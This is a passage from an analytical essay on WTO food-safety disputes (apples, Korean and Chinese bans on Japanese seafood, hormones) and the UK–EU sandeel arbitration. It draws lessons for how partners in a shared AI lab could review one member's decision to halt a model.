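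This outcome shows that a careful standard of review can leave a dispute unresolved when the institution applying it lacks the necessary powers. If the appeal judges of a shared AI lab could correct a legal error but not obtain the missing facts, a halt might continue only because the first judges had made mistakes. The lab's founders could let the appeal judges send a case back to the first judges, with a short deadline. They would also have to decide whether the model stays off in the meantime, since in a fast-moving field that decision may settle the dispute.

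### Australia's apples: checking each step

The Appellate Body returned to the standard of review in *Australia – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples from New Zealand* (2010). New Zealand had asked for access to the Australian market in January 1999, and Australian officials published their final risk analysis in November 2006. According to the WTO report, they proposed to admit the apples under strict conditions to guard against fire blight, European canker (a fungal disease) and the apple leafcurling midge (an insect). In their "semi-quantitative" assessment, they estimated numerically how likely each pest was to enter, establish itself and spread, described the consequences in words, and combined the two.

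New Zealand complained that the wait of almost eight years was undue delay. It lost on this point because it had challenged the import conditions without showing that the conditions themselves caused the delay. A complainant that objects to a slow procedure therefore has to challenge the procedure, and should do so while it is still running.

Australia tried to use the 2008 ruling to defend its science. Many of its estimates were expert judgements, and it argued that the panel should have accepted any that fell within a range the scientific community could consider legitimate. The Appellate Body refused to extend the standard that far. Governments have this freedom in choosing the science they rely on, but a panel may examine more closely how they reason from it, including whether the evidence sufficiently supports their intermediate conclusions. Experts may use their judgement where data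 are scarce, but they have to explain how they reached it. The Appellate Body upheld the finding that Australia's conditions for fire blight and the midge did not rest on a proper risk assessment.

The stricter approach makes sense for an assessment built from many estimates, because one inflated estimate can raise the final result even if the others are sound. AI risk assessments would have the same structure and even less data, so they would depend heavily on judgement. A shared lab could require evaluators to record the evidence and reasoning behind each estimate, which would let partners find the estimate that a doubtful halt depended on. A member could not reasonably be expected to produce this record on the first day of an emergency, but it would have time to do so before seeking to make its halt permanent.

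## Bans on Japanese seafood after Fukushima: safety claims between political rivals

In the salmon and hormones disputes, the suspected motive was commercial. Japan's neighbours had political as well as safety reasons to restrict its food after March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. Japan challenged South Korea's restrictions at the WTO and lost on appeal in 2019. When China banned Japanese seafood in 2023, Japan negotiated. China partly reopened its market in 2025 but closed it again that November, during a quarrel over Taiwan.

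### Korea's bans and Japan's alternative

South Korea tightened its rules in stages. In 2011 it demanded extra tests on Japanese foods other than fish and livestock products. In 2012 it banned Alaska pollock from one prefecture and Pacific cod from five. In September 2013, after leaks at the plant became public, it banned all fishery products from eight prefectures and extended the extra tests to fish and livestock products from the whole country. Korea already checked samples from every Japanese consignment for radioactive caesium and iodine. A reading well below its safety limit could trigger the extra tests, which checked for substances such as strontium and plutonium.

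Japan's complaint did not invoke Article 2.2 or 5.1, so nobody had to decide whether scientific evidence or a risk assessment supported these measures. Japan argued that the measures discriminated against its products and restricted trade more than necessary. Its one proposed alternative was to test only for caesium and reject any food with more than 100 becquerels per kilogram (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). Korea already used this limit, which was a tenth of the Codex limit. The accident had released much more caesium than strontium or plutonium, so Japan reasoned that food with little caesium would also contain safe levels of the other two.

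The panel largely agreed with Japan in February 2018. Korea had adopted the Codex benchmark, which limits consumers' radiation dose from food to 1 millisievert a year. The panel found that Japan's alternative would keep Korean consumers below this limit even if all their food came from Japan. Japan's worst-case estimate was 0.94 millisieverts. Before the accident, Japanese products had made up only 0.37 percent of the Korean food market.

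The panel accepted that Korea had good reason to adopt the early measures. In 2011 there was too little data, and in 2012 Japan itself considered the cod and pollock unsafe to sell. But the panel concluded that by 2013 the data showed caesium tests would be enough, so the blanket ban and the new tests were too strict from the start, except for the ban on cod from two prefectures where Japan still restricted it. It also concluded that by September 2015, when the WTO set up the panel, Korea no longer had grounds to keep any of the measures.

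The panel also found arbitrary discrimination and concluded from this that the measures were a disguised restriction on trade. As more direct evidence of motive, Japan had offered statements by Korean officials that it considered protectionist, but the panel saw no need to examine them.

### A level of protection that is more than a number

The WTO Appellate Body's *Korea – Import Bans, and Testing and Certification Requirements for Radionuclides* (2019) reversed the panel's findings on discrimination and on Japan's milder alternative. It first considered Korea's level of protection, which Korea described as keeping radioactivity in food at the levels of the ordinary environment and "as low as reasonably achievable", with the dose below 1 millisievert a year. The panel had accepted this description of two qualitative aims and a numerical limit, but then mainly examined whether Japan's alternative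 would keep the dose below the limit.

The Appellate Body held that an alternative must achieve every part of the government's level of protection, unless the panel explains why a part does not count. This makes sense because a government that wants the lowest dose it can reasonably achieve might reject 0.94 millisieverts even though it is below the limit.

The panel had noticed reasons to doubt the qualitative aims. "As low as reasonably achievable", a principle of radiation protection, describes a process with no clear end point, and the panel saw no evidence that Korea had followed it before the dispute. The Appellate Body said these points could have mattered if the panel had drawn a conclusion from them. It added that panels would normally give weight to a government's own definition of its level of protection, particularly if the government set it in advance and expressed it consistently.

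The Appellate Body therefore did not approve Korea's formula, but the case shows how much a flexible formula can help a defendant. The complainant has to prove that its alternative is good enough, and the defendant can keep replying that it wanted slightly more protection.

A member of a shared AI lab might honestly want the risk of a model escaping to be "as low as reasonably achievable", since nobody can yet reliably quantify that risk. But it could also use that phrase to reject every safeguard short of a halt. The founders could allow qualitative levels of protection but require each member to state, before any dispute, what evidence would satisfy it.

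### Danger at the source

Japan's discrimination claim under Article 2.3 depended on whether similar conditions prevailed in Japan and elsewhere. The panel mainly compared the food, and concluded that conditions were similar because Japanese and foreign products both generally stayed within Korea's limits. Korea objected that Japan had an active source of contamination and other countries did not.

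The Appellate Body agreed that the panel had looked too narrowly. A panel must also consider conditions in the exporting country that could affect a product, even if they have not yet done so. The panel itself had noted that radioactive substances can be more concentrated near their source, and one of its experts thought Japanese food probably contained more caesium than other food, although both were far below the limit. But the panel then treated the releases from Fukushima as part of a worldwide background that included fallout from weapons tests and the Chernobyl accident. The Appellate Body objected only to how the panel had compared conditions, so it did not decide whether they were similar.

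This principle makes sense for AI. Two models may get the same results on every safety test even though one comes from a site with weak security, where someone could steal or alter it. A member could reasonably treat that model more strictly. But a danger that has not appeared in any test is easy to exaggerate. The salmon ruling's requirement that members count undetected dangers consistently is a partial remedy.

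### How Korea avoided a ruling on its duty to investigate

Korea had described its measures as provisional, so the panel also examined them under Article 5.7. It found that the evidence had been insufficient in 2011, but not in 2012 or 2013. In 2014, Korea announced a review of its 2013 measures but never finished it. The panel saw no evidence of work on the review after September 2014 and no legitimate reason for stopping.

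The WTO Appellate Body held that the panel had exceeded its mandate by making these findings, and declared them all "moot and of no legal effect". Japan had made no claim under Article 5.7. Korea had cited the article as context, not to excuse its measures, and had argued that gaps in the evidence made it harder for Japan to prove its other claims.

The procedural point may be correct, but the result is unsatisfactory because Korea could argue that the evidence was insufficient without any binding ruling on whether it had tried to improve that evidence. The treaty for a shared AI lab could prevent this by requiring any member that claims the evidence is insufficient, for whatever legal purpose, to investigate and review.

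After the appeal, Korea was still at fault for how it had published its measures, but it could keep the ban and the extra tests. According to *Import Bans, and Testing and Certification Requirements for Radionuclides*, a case summary from the US trade representative's office, Japan had requested consultations on 21 May 2015. Almost four years later, Japan still did not know whether the ban was lawful.

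### China's ban and its partial reopening

China had also restricted Japanese food since 2011. It imposed a wider ban after Japan decided to release water from the Fukushima plant, where the operator needed the space occupied by more than 1,000 tanks to dismantle the reactors. Treatment removes most radioactive substances from the water, but not tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The release into the Pacific began on 24 August 2023, and China suspended imports of all Japanese aquatic products the same day. Hong Kong and Macao also introduced restrictions, as ASIL's *Reasserting the Role of Science* recounts.

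China gave health reasons from the start. Xinhua's *China Suspends Imports of All Japanese Aquatic Products* (2023) reports a customs statement that the suspension was meant to prevent radioactive contamination and protect consumers, and that it complied with Chinese food law and the SPS Agreement. *China imposes import suspension on Japanese aquatic products* (Zhong, 2023) quotes a customs official as saying that Japan had acted unilaterally despite strong international doubts.

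On 31 August China notified the WTO of the ban as an emergency measure. It told the organisation that the discharge posed "uncontrollable risks to public health and food safety", according to Asia Business Daily's *China Notifies WTO of Suspension on Japanese Seafood Imports*. Governments may act without delay in an emergency, but they must notify other members immediately and consider their comments, according to a WTO guide reprinted in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025).

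Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the ban "totally unacceptable" in its reply to the WTO and urged China to repeal it immediately. Japan said it had consistently explained the safety of the release, including in the SPS Committee. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that sets nuclear safety standards, had concluded in July 2023, after a two-year review, that the plan was consistent with those standards and would have a negligible radiological effect on people and the environment. The agency added that this was not an endorsement of Japan's decision to release the water.

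China Daily's *China stands firm in decision to ban Japanese aquatic products* quotes a Chinese response to such assurances, which was that uncertainty about long-term and widespread harm was enough to justify restrictions. Japan made a similar argument about fire blight in 2003 and lost, because scientific uncertainty is not the same as insufficient evidence. Under the 2008 hormones ruling, the IAEA's review would not bind China, but it would be evidence that a risk assessment was possible. China would have had to identify a gap in that review. It could have pointed out that the release would last for decades and that the favourable conclusion depended on the treatment system continuing to work.

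More monitoring could address that concern, and for a time both governments tried this. In September 2024 they announced that China would take part in monitoring under the IAEA and collect its own samples. In June 2025 Chinese customs said the monitoring had found nothing abnormal and, subject to conditions, reopened the market to seafood from all but ten of Japan's 47 prefectures. Up to this point, China had largely done what a government with a real concern should do under Article 5.7, which is to restrict, investigate and then review.

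Politics could also explain Beijing's decisions. According to Jiji Press' *15 years on*, an article marking the anniversary of the accident, Beijing had long adjusted its restrictions based on its relations with Tokyo. The reopening followed an agreement with the government of Shigeru Ishiba, then Japan's prime minister.

In November 2025 Ishiba's successor, Sanae Takaichi, suggested Japan might act if China used coercion against Taiwan. China then stopped the seafood imports that had only just resumed. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the Chinese people were very unhappy with Japan and its seafood would find no market in China even if imports resumed. The ministry also gave a regulatory reason, saying Japan had not supplied promised technical documents. An official at a Japanese food company told Jiji Press that China was using seafood as a diplomatic card without scientific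 grounds. The stop was still in force in March 2026, and many observers expected Japan to remain in a difficult position for some time.

Japan does not appear to have asked for a WTO panel on either Chinese ban. It could have done so despite the loss of the Appellate Body. RIETI, a Japanese research institute for economic policy, pointed out after the 2023 ban that an interim appeal arrangement among some WTO members could still produce a final ruling against China. Its loss to Korea may have deterred Japan, or it may have expected more from talks. Negotiation reopened much of the Chinese market in under two years, whereas litigation had failed to reopen Korea's. But without a ruling that defined when China could impose a ban, Japan lost that access when political relations worsened.

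### What could reveal a political motive

China's two bans differ most clearly in their timing. The first began on the day of the release, just as Korea's blanket ban had followed the disclosure of leaks. Both dates fit a concern about safety, though a government looking for a pretext might also have chosen them. The second ban followed a political remark, and China reported no new contamination to explain it.

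No SPS rule makes suspicious timing unlawful, but a panel could treat it like the unexplained reversal in the salmon dispute, as evidence that supports a finding of disguised restriction without proving it. China's best answer would be that the documents were missing. A panel could ask what they contained, when Japan had promised them, and why China had let imports resume without them.

The date a government lifts a restriction may be as revealing as the date it imposes one. Jiji Press observes that China usually lifts such restrictions after a change of government in the exporting country. A change of government does not affect the amount of radiation in fish, so this pattern, if it holds, is stronger evidence of a pretext than a single suspicious date, which might be a coincidence.

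The timing of a halt would be harder to interpret in a shared AI lab. A quarrel over Taiwan does not make Japanese seafood more dangerous, but it could make a joint AI project less safe if a member began to fear that its partners' staff would steal a model or sabotage its safeguards. A halt during a political crisis might therefore be honest, but the member that called it should have to explain how the crisis had changed the risk and whether tighter access controls would deal with it.

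How a government responds to monitoring data is probably a better guide to its motives. By June 2025 China had taken part in the monitoring and accepted the results, so its partners could ask what had changed since then instead of arguing over whose science to believe. This test works only if a member has said in advance which results would end its restriction, or has already lifted the restriction because of those results. A government that never finishes its review, like Korea, avoids the question. The loss of the Article 5.7 findings in Korea's case therefore matters for detecting pretexts as well as for procedure.

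Nuclear plants in many countries, including China, release tritium in normal operation. Under Article 5.5, Japan could ask why China tolerates those releases but bans fish because of Fukushima's. China has answered that water from a plant with melted reactor cores differs from ordinary cooling water. The Korean ruling helps China because it requires adjudicators to consider conditions at the source. They would then have to decide whether treatment had removed the difference, but answering that scientific question would reveal little about motive.

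It may be more useful to check whether a restriction matches the hazard it is supposed to prevent. The panel in the Korean case noted that Korea applied its import bans according to the nationality of the fishing vessel or the location of the packing plant, whatever the fish's origin or contamination. Such a rule could block fish from clean waters. Korea may have chosen it for convenience, since officials can check a ship's papers more easily than where it fished. In a shared AI lab, a halt that covered models built by one member's staff but not equally capable models built by others would raise the same suspicion of a pretext.

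A case about seafood alone would also miss much of the evidence. The Straits Times' *China-bound exports of Japanese sake, food items delayed amid row* (2026) reports that Chinese customs took twice as long to clear some Japanese sake after Takaichi's remarks. Trade sources said officials had asked whether shipments had passed through prefectures such as Fukushima or Tokyo, although sealed bottles are unlikely to become contaminated on the way. China had also urged its citizens not to visit Japan and tightened controls on exports of goods with military uses. After an earlier dispute over islands in the East China Sea, Chinese customs had delayed even electronic parts, which pose no food-safety risk.

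The rule against undue delay might cover the sake inspections, but the SPS Agreement does not apply to travel advice or military exports. A panel could still consider those measures as evidence of why China stopped the seafood imports. The founders of a shared AI lab should expressly allow its judges to consider similar evidence, since a member that called the model unsafe to pressure its partners could also withhold chips or refuse visas to researchers.

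## UK–Sandeel (2025): judging one party's closure of a shared fishery

In the trade disputes, governments closed their own markets to foreign goods. The United Kingdom's sandeel closure was more like halting a shared project. In March 2024, the UK banned fishing for sandeel in the English waters of the North Sea and in all Scottish waters. European Union boats had a treaty right to fish there, and the two sides set the total catch together. The UK said the closure would help seabirds. The EU challenged it under the Trade and Cooperation Agreement (TCA), which has governed relations between them since Brexit. Wolters Kluwer's *Sandeels and Sovereignty* describes the case as the first to reach a hearing under that treaty.

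The three arbitrators had to decide whether science supported the closure, much as a WTO panel would, although this was not an SPS dispute because it did not concern unsafe food or imported disease. They also had to decide whether the UK had considered its partner's rights before it acted, which the SPS tests do not directly cover.

### The closure and the treaty

Sandeel are small, eel-like fish that live around sandbanks. Puffins, kittiwakes, seals and larger fish eat them, and factories turn them into fishmeal and oil. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered the case. According to its *Ruling* (2025), the UK and the EU agreed a total catch each year after taking advice from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental science organisation, and divided it in fixed shares. Denmark held most of the EU's share.

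ICES aims to leave enough sandeel in the sea to breed, but does not check whether enough remain for particular predators. In 2000 the EU tried to address this problem by closing an area off north-east England and eastern Scotland, because seabirds there were breeding less successfully. The UK kept that closure after Brexit and added the much larger one in 2024.

The UK and Scottish governments decided separately because fisheries policy is largely devolved. For English waters, three public bodies reviewed the scientific literature and used a computer model of the North Sea food web. They predicted that ending sandeel fishing in UK waters would increase the total weight of seabirds in the North Sea by 4 to 8 percent over about ten years. The Scottish Government relied on its own literature review, which did not use a model.

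The EU bore almost all the cost of the closure. Its boats had historically landed over 99 percent of the sandeel from English waters by value, and British officials estimated the cost to non-UK vessels at £354 million over ten years. The UK had not allocated any of its own sandeel quota since 2021. This could mean it gave up its own catch first, or that the closure cost it little. But the EU did not dispute the closure's ecological aim, so the case does not show whether arbitrators could have detected a pretext.

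The TCA let each side adopt conservation measures for its own waters, provided it based them on the best available scientific advice and had regard to certain principles, including proportionality and non-discrimination. But each side had also promised the other's boats full access to its waters, up to their agreed shares, during an "adjustment period" that ended on 30 June 2026. The UK argued that this promise did not limit its conservation powers. The tribunal disagreed, because that reading would have left the promise with no meaningful content. The UK could choose how much protection to give seabirds, but had to meet the treaty's conditions in doing so.

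A shared AI lab would need to settle the same conflict in its founding treaty. If members have both a right to halt the work and a right to take part in it, one will eventually argue that the right to halt cancels the right to take part.

The EU requested consultations on 16 April 2024 and arbitration on 25 October. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Publication of Ruling in Arbitration Concerning UK-Sandeel* (2025), the EU argued that the closure was not based on the best available scientific advice, and that the UK had not had regard to the principle that measures must be proportionate and non-discriminatory. It added that either failure would also breach the UK's promise of full access. The tribunal held a hearing in January 2025 and ruled on 28 April, and the court published the ruling on 2 May.

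### What counts as the best available advice

Both sides agreed that basing a measure on advice means using the advice as its foundation. The measure must have a "rational or objective relationship" to the advice, as WTO law has also required since the hormones ruling, but it does not have to conform to it. A government may weigh other relevant factors alongside the science.

The tribunal's rational-relationship test resembles WTO law, but the tribunal took it from what the parties had agreed. The TCA requires arbitrators to take relevant WTO interpretations into account, and the EU filed the WTO appeal ruling on Japanese apples as a legal authority. The tribunal accepted that it could consider WTO agreements alongside the law of the sea. But it cited no SPS report when it interpreted "based on" and "best available scientific advice", or when it decided how closely to review the science.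 It also declined to decide whether a 1997 WTO ruling on the burden of proof in a dispute over wool shirts applied, because the ordinary rule that each side must prove the facts it relies on was enough.

The tribunal held that scientific advice should be objective, transparent (open to scrutiny and corroboration by others), supported by evidence and methodologically rigorous within a scientific discipline. The "best available" advice is the best that a government had or could reasonably have obtained when it made its decision, so a government cannot avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it.

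These definitions would suit a shared AI lab. A member that could have had a model tested before extending a halt would have to explain why it had not. The transparency requirement would be harder to meet if the member relied on secret intelligence, such as evidence of an attempt to steal the model. The founders would then have to let a few evaluators with security clearance check the evidence, or accept that some well-founded halts would fail.

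The tribunal also assessed each closure against the advice behind it, so advice that only the English decision had relied on could neither support nor undermine the Scottish one. This seems stricter than the hormones ruling, and would make it harder to defend a pretextual halt with a study found later. But the tribunal was separating two governments' decisions, not ruling on late evidence, so the comparison is only suggestive.

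The TCA also has a precautionary provision, under which a lack of adequate scientific information does not justify postponing conservation measures. The UK argued that this would justify the closure even if the UK's science was inadequate. The EU replied that a government cannot invoke precaution if it failed to obtain advice within its reach. The UK conceded that a government that had decided not to seek readily available information could not invoke precaution in good faith.

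The tribunal accepted that precaution can apply where evidence is uncertain as well as where it is insufficient. This is broader than Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, under which uncertainty alone is not enough. But the tribunal said it would decide only if necessary whether precaution could justify a measure based on defective science. It then dismissed the EU's scientific claim.

### The missing Norwegian catch

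The tribunal said it would check only whether the advice behind the closure qualified as scientific and had a rational relationship to the measure. It would not resolve scientific controversies or give its own advice. A complainant could win by producing better advice or more compelling evidence, or by showing that the existing advice was "irredeemably flawed". The UK had wanted the EU to provide a rival model, but showing that the advice was irredeemably flawed did not require one. Both sides accepted that a flaw mattered only if it materially affected the results.

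The EU concentrated on the model behind the English closure. The model covered the whole North Sea, so the advisers had to estimate how much of the sandeel catch came from UK waters. They used 58 percent, the average for 2003 to 2020, but counted only the catches of UK and EU boats. The EU calculated that with Norway's catch included, the share for 2011 to 2020 would be 39 percent, which would make a closure of UK waters less useful to seabirds.

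The UK answered that there was no public information on where Norwegian boats had caught their fish. Its advisers had also published results for a share of 38 percent, almost the same as the EU's figure. With that share, the predicted gain in seabirds appeared to fall from 7 to 4 percent.

The tribunal was not entirely satisfied with this answer. It could not see why the advisers had not used other data that included Norway, and said the omission raised questions about their rigour and probably led them to overestimate the benefits. But it also could not tell how the EU had arrived at 39 percent, and held that the EU had not shown that the Norwegian data would have changed the model's results. For lack of evidence, it rejected a separate objection to another model's assumption that fishing pressure would stay constant until 2100.

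The result is reasonable for a test of whether advice is scientific, because the advisers had disclosed a range that covered the EU's figure and still showed a benefit. Evaluators at a shared AI lab could similarly protect an honest halt by publishing their results under less favourable assumptions. But a gain of 4 percent is a weaker reason to impose heavy costs than a gain of 7 percent, so an error that leaves the scientific basis intact may still matter in weighing costs against benefits. The lab would also have to give every member access to the underlying data, or members challenging a halt might be unable to prove that an error was material.

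The EU also argued, more broadly, that even if the advice was sound, it did not support closing all UK waters of the North Sea, because nesting seabirds can feed only within a limited distance of their colonies. ICES had advised in 2023 that it would make sense to study how targeted closures could maximise benefits and minimise costs. The tribunal nevertheless dismissed the scientific claim against both closures.

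### Why only the English closure failed

The tribunal reached the following results unanimously.

| The EU's claim | English waters | Scottish waters |
|---|---|---|
| No basis in the best available scientific advice | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| No regard to proportionality | Upheld | Dismissed |
| No regard to non-discrimination | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Breach of the promise of full access | Upheld as a consequence | No breach found |

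Because the treaty required each side to "have regard to" proportionality, the tribunal looked at how each government had made its decision. It examined the benefits and costs of each closure and whether an alternative was available.

The UK Government's *Response to arbitration tribunal final report* says the decision on English waters did not have sufficient regard to proportionality, "specifically in relation to EU rights during the adjustment period". On this account, the government had failed to weigh the EU's temporary right of full access. Officials had, however, estimated how much money EU boats would lose and acknowledged that the closure would mainly affect them. The UK and Scottish governments had both published economic assessments, so these alone cannot explain why the Scottish closure survived.

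The tribunal found that the UK had failed to have regard to the principle of proportionality when it decided on the English ban. That leaves open whether the UK could lawfully close the same waters after a better decision, so Wolters Kluwer's report that the tribunal found the ban disproportionate is not quite accurate. The government's term, "procedural error", is not quite accurate either, because the fault also put the UK in breach of its promise of access.

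The EU and the UK also disagreed about what had to happen next. The European Commission said the UK had to comply immediately and report its measures within 30 days (EU Reporter, 2025). The UK said it had no legal obligation to reopen English waters while it worked on compliance. On 25 June 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer, it announced that the English closure would stay. It said a new decision-making process, with updated advice and evidence, had corrected the failings the tribunal identified. The EU had not responded when Wolters Kluwer's article appeared.

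The EU had won on English waters, but its boats still could not fish for sandeel there. The season runs from 1 April to 31 July, so the 2024 season had ended before the ruling, and only five weeks of the 2025 season remained when the UK confirmed the closure.

### Weighing partners' rights in a shared AI lab

A halt can be scientifically sound and still be unlawful because the member that ordered it ignored its partners' rights. The SPS Agreement protects exporters mainly through a test of whether a less restrictive measure would work. A duty to weigh partners' rights requires more of the halting member. That member would have to consider what its partners had been promised, such as a share of computing time or access to a finished model, and explain why the danger justified suspending those benefits.

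The UK's response shows that such a duty is weak if a member can comply by repeating its decision with better reasons. It would correct an honest member's oversight but do little to stop a pretextual halt. The founders could strengthen it by letting judges decide whether the halt is proportionate, as well as whether the member considered proportionality. They would also need to adapt it to emergencies. British authorities began collecting evidence in October 2021, more than two years before the closure, but a member that believed a model was escaping might have only hours. It could reasonably act first and finish the weighing within days.

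The fishery was also an easier subject for arbitration than an AI system would be. ICES advises on sandeel stocks every year, and scientists had published the first version of the food-web model in 2007. Evaluators of a new AI model would have no comparable record, and there might be no scientific body that all members already trusted.

Halting a shared AI lab would also have different consequences from closing the sandeel fishery. Even by the British advisers' estimate, 42 percent of the UK and EU sandeel catch had come from outside UK waters, and boats could keep fishing there. A full halt at the lab would leave its members no other part of the project to work on. Danish crews could also return to the same sandbanks if the closure ended, but a lab left idle for the 13 months between the closure and the ruling might never regain its position.

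## What the cases show together: outcomes, delay and measured protectionism

The sandeel arbitration took a year from the EU's request for consultations to the ruling. All eight WTO disputes described so far took longer. Five lasted more than three years, and several ended with the restriction still in place.

### Who won, and why

The table below shows the number of full months from the request for consultations, which formally starts a WTO complaint, to the final ruling. The last column gives the time from that ruling to any change in the measure.

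| Dispute | Measure | Why it fell or stood | Months to final ruling | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EC–Hormones* (1998) | Ban on meat from hormone-treated cattle | Fell: no assessment of the specific risk | 18 | The EC revised the ban after more than five years, but kept it |
| *Australia–Salmon* (1998) | Ban on uncooked Canadian salmon | Fell: no proper risk assessment; disguised restriction | 36 | Australia lifted the ban after about nine months |
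| *Japan–Agricultural Products* (1999) | Separate tests for each variety of fruit | Fell: too little evidence, and for some fruit no risk assessment | 22 | Japan dropped the tests after ten months |
| *Japan–Apples* (2003) | Strict conditions for American apples | Fell: too little evidence; inadequate risk assessment | 20 | Japan relaxed the conditions after seven months, but a panel rejected most of the new ones |
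| *EC–Biotech* (2006) | Moratorium on GM approvals; nine national bans | Moratorium fell for undue delay, bans for lack of a supporting risk assessment | 40 | The EU was still reporting on approvals in 2026 |
| *US–Continued Suspension* (2008) | Europe's revised hormone ban | Undecided | 47 | The ban stayed |
| *Australia–Apples* (2010) | Conditions for New Zealand apples | Fell in part: no proper risk assessment | 38 | Australia adopted new conditions after eight months |
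| *Korea–Radionuclides* (2019) | Bans and extra tests on Japanese food | Mostly stood: the panel had made legal errors | 46 | Korea could keep the bans and tests |
| *UK–Sandeel* (2025, not a WTO case) | Closure of a shared fishery | English closure fell on proportionality; Scottish closure stood | 12 | The UK confirmed the English closure two months later |

The hormones figure is for Canada's complaint, which the European Commission's *WT/DS48* dates to 28 June 1996. USTR's *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)* dates the start of the second hormones case to 8 November 2004, two days before the date Cho gives.

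In the eight WTO disputes, Korea is the only defending government that kept most of its measures because of a ruling in its favour, and even that ruling did not approve them. Europe also kept its hormone ban in 2008, but without a ruling on whether the ban was lawful.

In the other six disputes, at least some of the measures failed because the government had no adequate risk assessment to support them. Korea avoided this test because Japan did not bring a claim under Article 2.2 or 5.1. A complainant should therefore ask for the assessment first, because its absence is easier to prove than a hidden motive.

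Adjudicators seldom found a disguised restriction. Three panels found one, in the disputes over hormones, salmon and Korea's bans, but only the salmon finding survived an appeal. Pretexts may have gone undetected in other cases, because once a measure has failed for lack of a risk assessment, the complainant has won and the adjudicators have less reason to consider the measure's purpose. Sincere governments can lose on their risk assessments too, so these rulings show which measures were poorly supported but are a poor guide to which were dishonest.

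The disputes also became slower. Only one of the four that began before 2003, the salmon case, took more than three years, while all four that began later did. The median for the whole group is 37 months, long enough for developers to release and replace several generations of AI models.

### What losing changed

A government that lost usually changed something within a year, but the change did not always satisfy the complainant. In the WTO salmon case, Australia missed its eight-month deadline, then lifted the ban in July 1999 and tightened quarantine for several other species of fish. The tighter quarantine removed part of the difference in treatment between salmon and other fish that had made the ban look suspicious.

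Canada challenged the new rules the same month. In February 2000 a panel accepted ten of the eleven new measures. It rejected a rule that salmon could leave quarantine only in "consumer-ready" form. It also found against the state of Tasmania, home of the salmon farms, which had closed most of its territory to some Canadian salmon without a risk assessment. Australia's national government had mostly complied, but Tasmania's government, which had a more direct interest in the industry, had added its own barrier.

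The two countries settled in May 2000. A letter from Australia's ambassador to the WTO set out the terms (Raby, 2000, *Dispute Settlement*). Salmon had to arrive with at least the heads, gills and guts removed, and importers had to declare that it would go only to approved processors or to retail sale. Australia would not approve processing plants in Tasmania or certain districts of Victoria and New South Wales. It also treated selling salmon scraps to bait shops as an unacceptable risk.

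After five years of litigation, Australia was roughly back to the draft advice of May 1995 that it had abandoned. This supports the suspicion that the 1996 reversal had little to do with science, but does not prove it, because the final terms were also a compromise between two governments.

Europe has been slower with GM crops. Twenty years after the ruling, it still reports to the WTO on its approvals. In June 2026, according to *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the Commission asked a committee of member states to authorise two GM soybeans and renew the approval of a GM maize. The votes produced "no opinion", so the drafts had to go to an appeal committee. Europe now has a procedure for moving forward when its members cannot agree, but the disagreement that caused the moratorium remains.

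### How the hormones dispute ended

Europe had until 13 May 1999 to bring its hormone ban into line with the first ruling. When it did not, the United States and Canada asked the WTO for permission to retaliate. Arbitrators set the amount for the United States at US$116.8 million a year, which USTR says was meant to match the yearly harm to American exports. From July 1999, the United States charged 100 percent duties on European products with that annual trade value. Canada received permission for C$11.3 million.

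The duties made the ban expensive for Europe, but Europe could still keep it. Exporters of the listed goods and their American customers bore the cost, while European beef farmers, who may have gained from the ban, did not. A government's willingness to endure sanctions for ten years is some evidence that it is sincere about its reasons for a measure, but the evidence is weaker when the people who bear the cost are not the people who benefit.

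Europe's attempt to end the duties produced the inconclusive ruling of 2008, which the parties understood differently, as a WTO news item (2008) records. The EC welcomed the freedom the ruling gave governments where science was uncertain, but was troubled that sanctions could continue after a government had complied, until a further dispute established its compliance. The United States and Canada complained that they had spent a great deal of time and money without learning whether the revised ban was lawful. They also thought the Appellate Body had loosened the rules against disguised restrictions, and that its strictness about conflicts of interest would leave panels with too few recognised scientists to consult.

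The EC's complaint has some merit. If sanctions last until compliance is proven, a government that has corrected its measure stays under sanctions for the length of another case. But the alternative is worse in one respect, because a government could end sanctions just by announcing that it had complied. Under either rule, the side that benefits from the existing situation has a reason to prolong the next case.

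A third round, which the parties never finished, began in December 2008, when the EC requested consultations on whether its 2003 ban complied. On 13 May 2009, ten years after Europe's original deadline, the United States and the EU signed a memorandum on beef. The EU expanded duty-free access for beef produced without certain growth hormones. The United States kept higher duties on a shorter list of European goods and might suspend them after three years. Both sides put the litigation on hold until at least February 2011.

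The settlement worked because it avoided the scientific question. American ranchers could sell more beef in Europe if they raised some cattle without the hormones, and Europe did not have to accept meat it considered unsafe. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2014) found the ban still in force five years later, with imports limited to a modest quantity of certified hormone-free beef. USTR still lists the case as pending.

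### Appeals that nobody can hear

All eight WTO disputes in the table ended while the Appellate Body was still working. Since 11 December 2019, a government that loses before a panel has been able to block the report by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals. Complainants would be better off if there were no right of appeal, because panel reports would then become binding.

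*US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026) reports that the United States, which accuses the Appellate Body of exceeding its mandate, blocked new appointments for the 100th time on 25 September 2026. The proposal it keeps rejecting has the support of 130 members. *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* (Kanth, 2026) reports that American officials argued at the June meeting that repeating the proposal did nothing for reform, since it would restore a body "with all of its fundamental problems". Colombia replied for the 130 that members have a duty to fill the vacancies while they discuss reform.

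The United States has also used the gap it created. In January 2026 a panel ruled against tax credits in the US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 that favoured domestic content, and in February the United States appealed. Naidu (2026) sees the appeal in *Into the Void* as a sign of a contradiction in the reform debate, because some of the members that demand new rules on other countries' subsidies have avoided the existing rules on their own subsidies.

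Jorge Castro, who directs the WTO's legal affairs division, cited 25 appeals into the void, including four over the past year, in Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Other counts are higher. He added that many governments choose not to appeal so that a ruling can take effect. A government that expects to need the rules itself has a reason to do the same.

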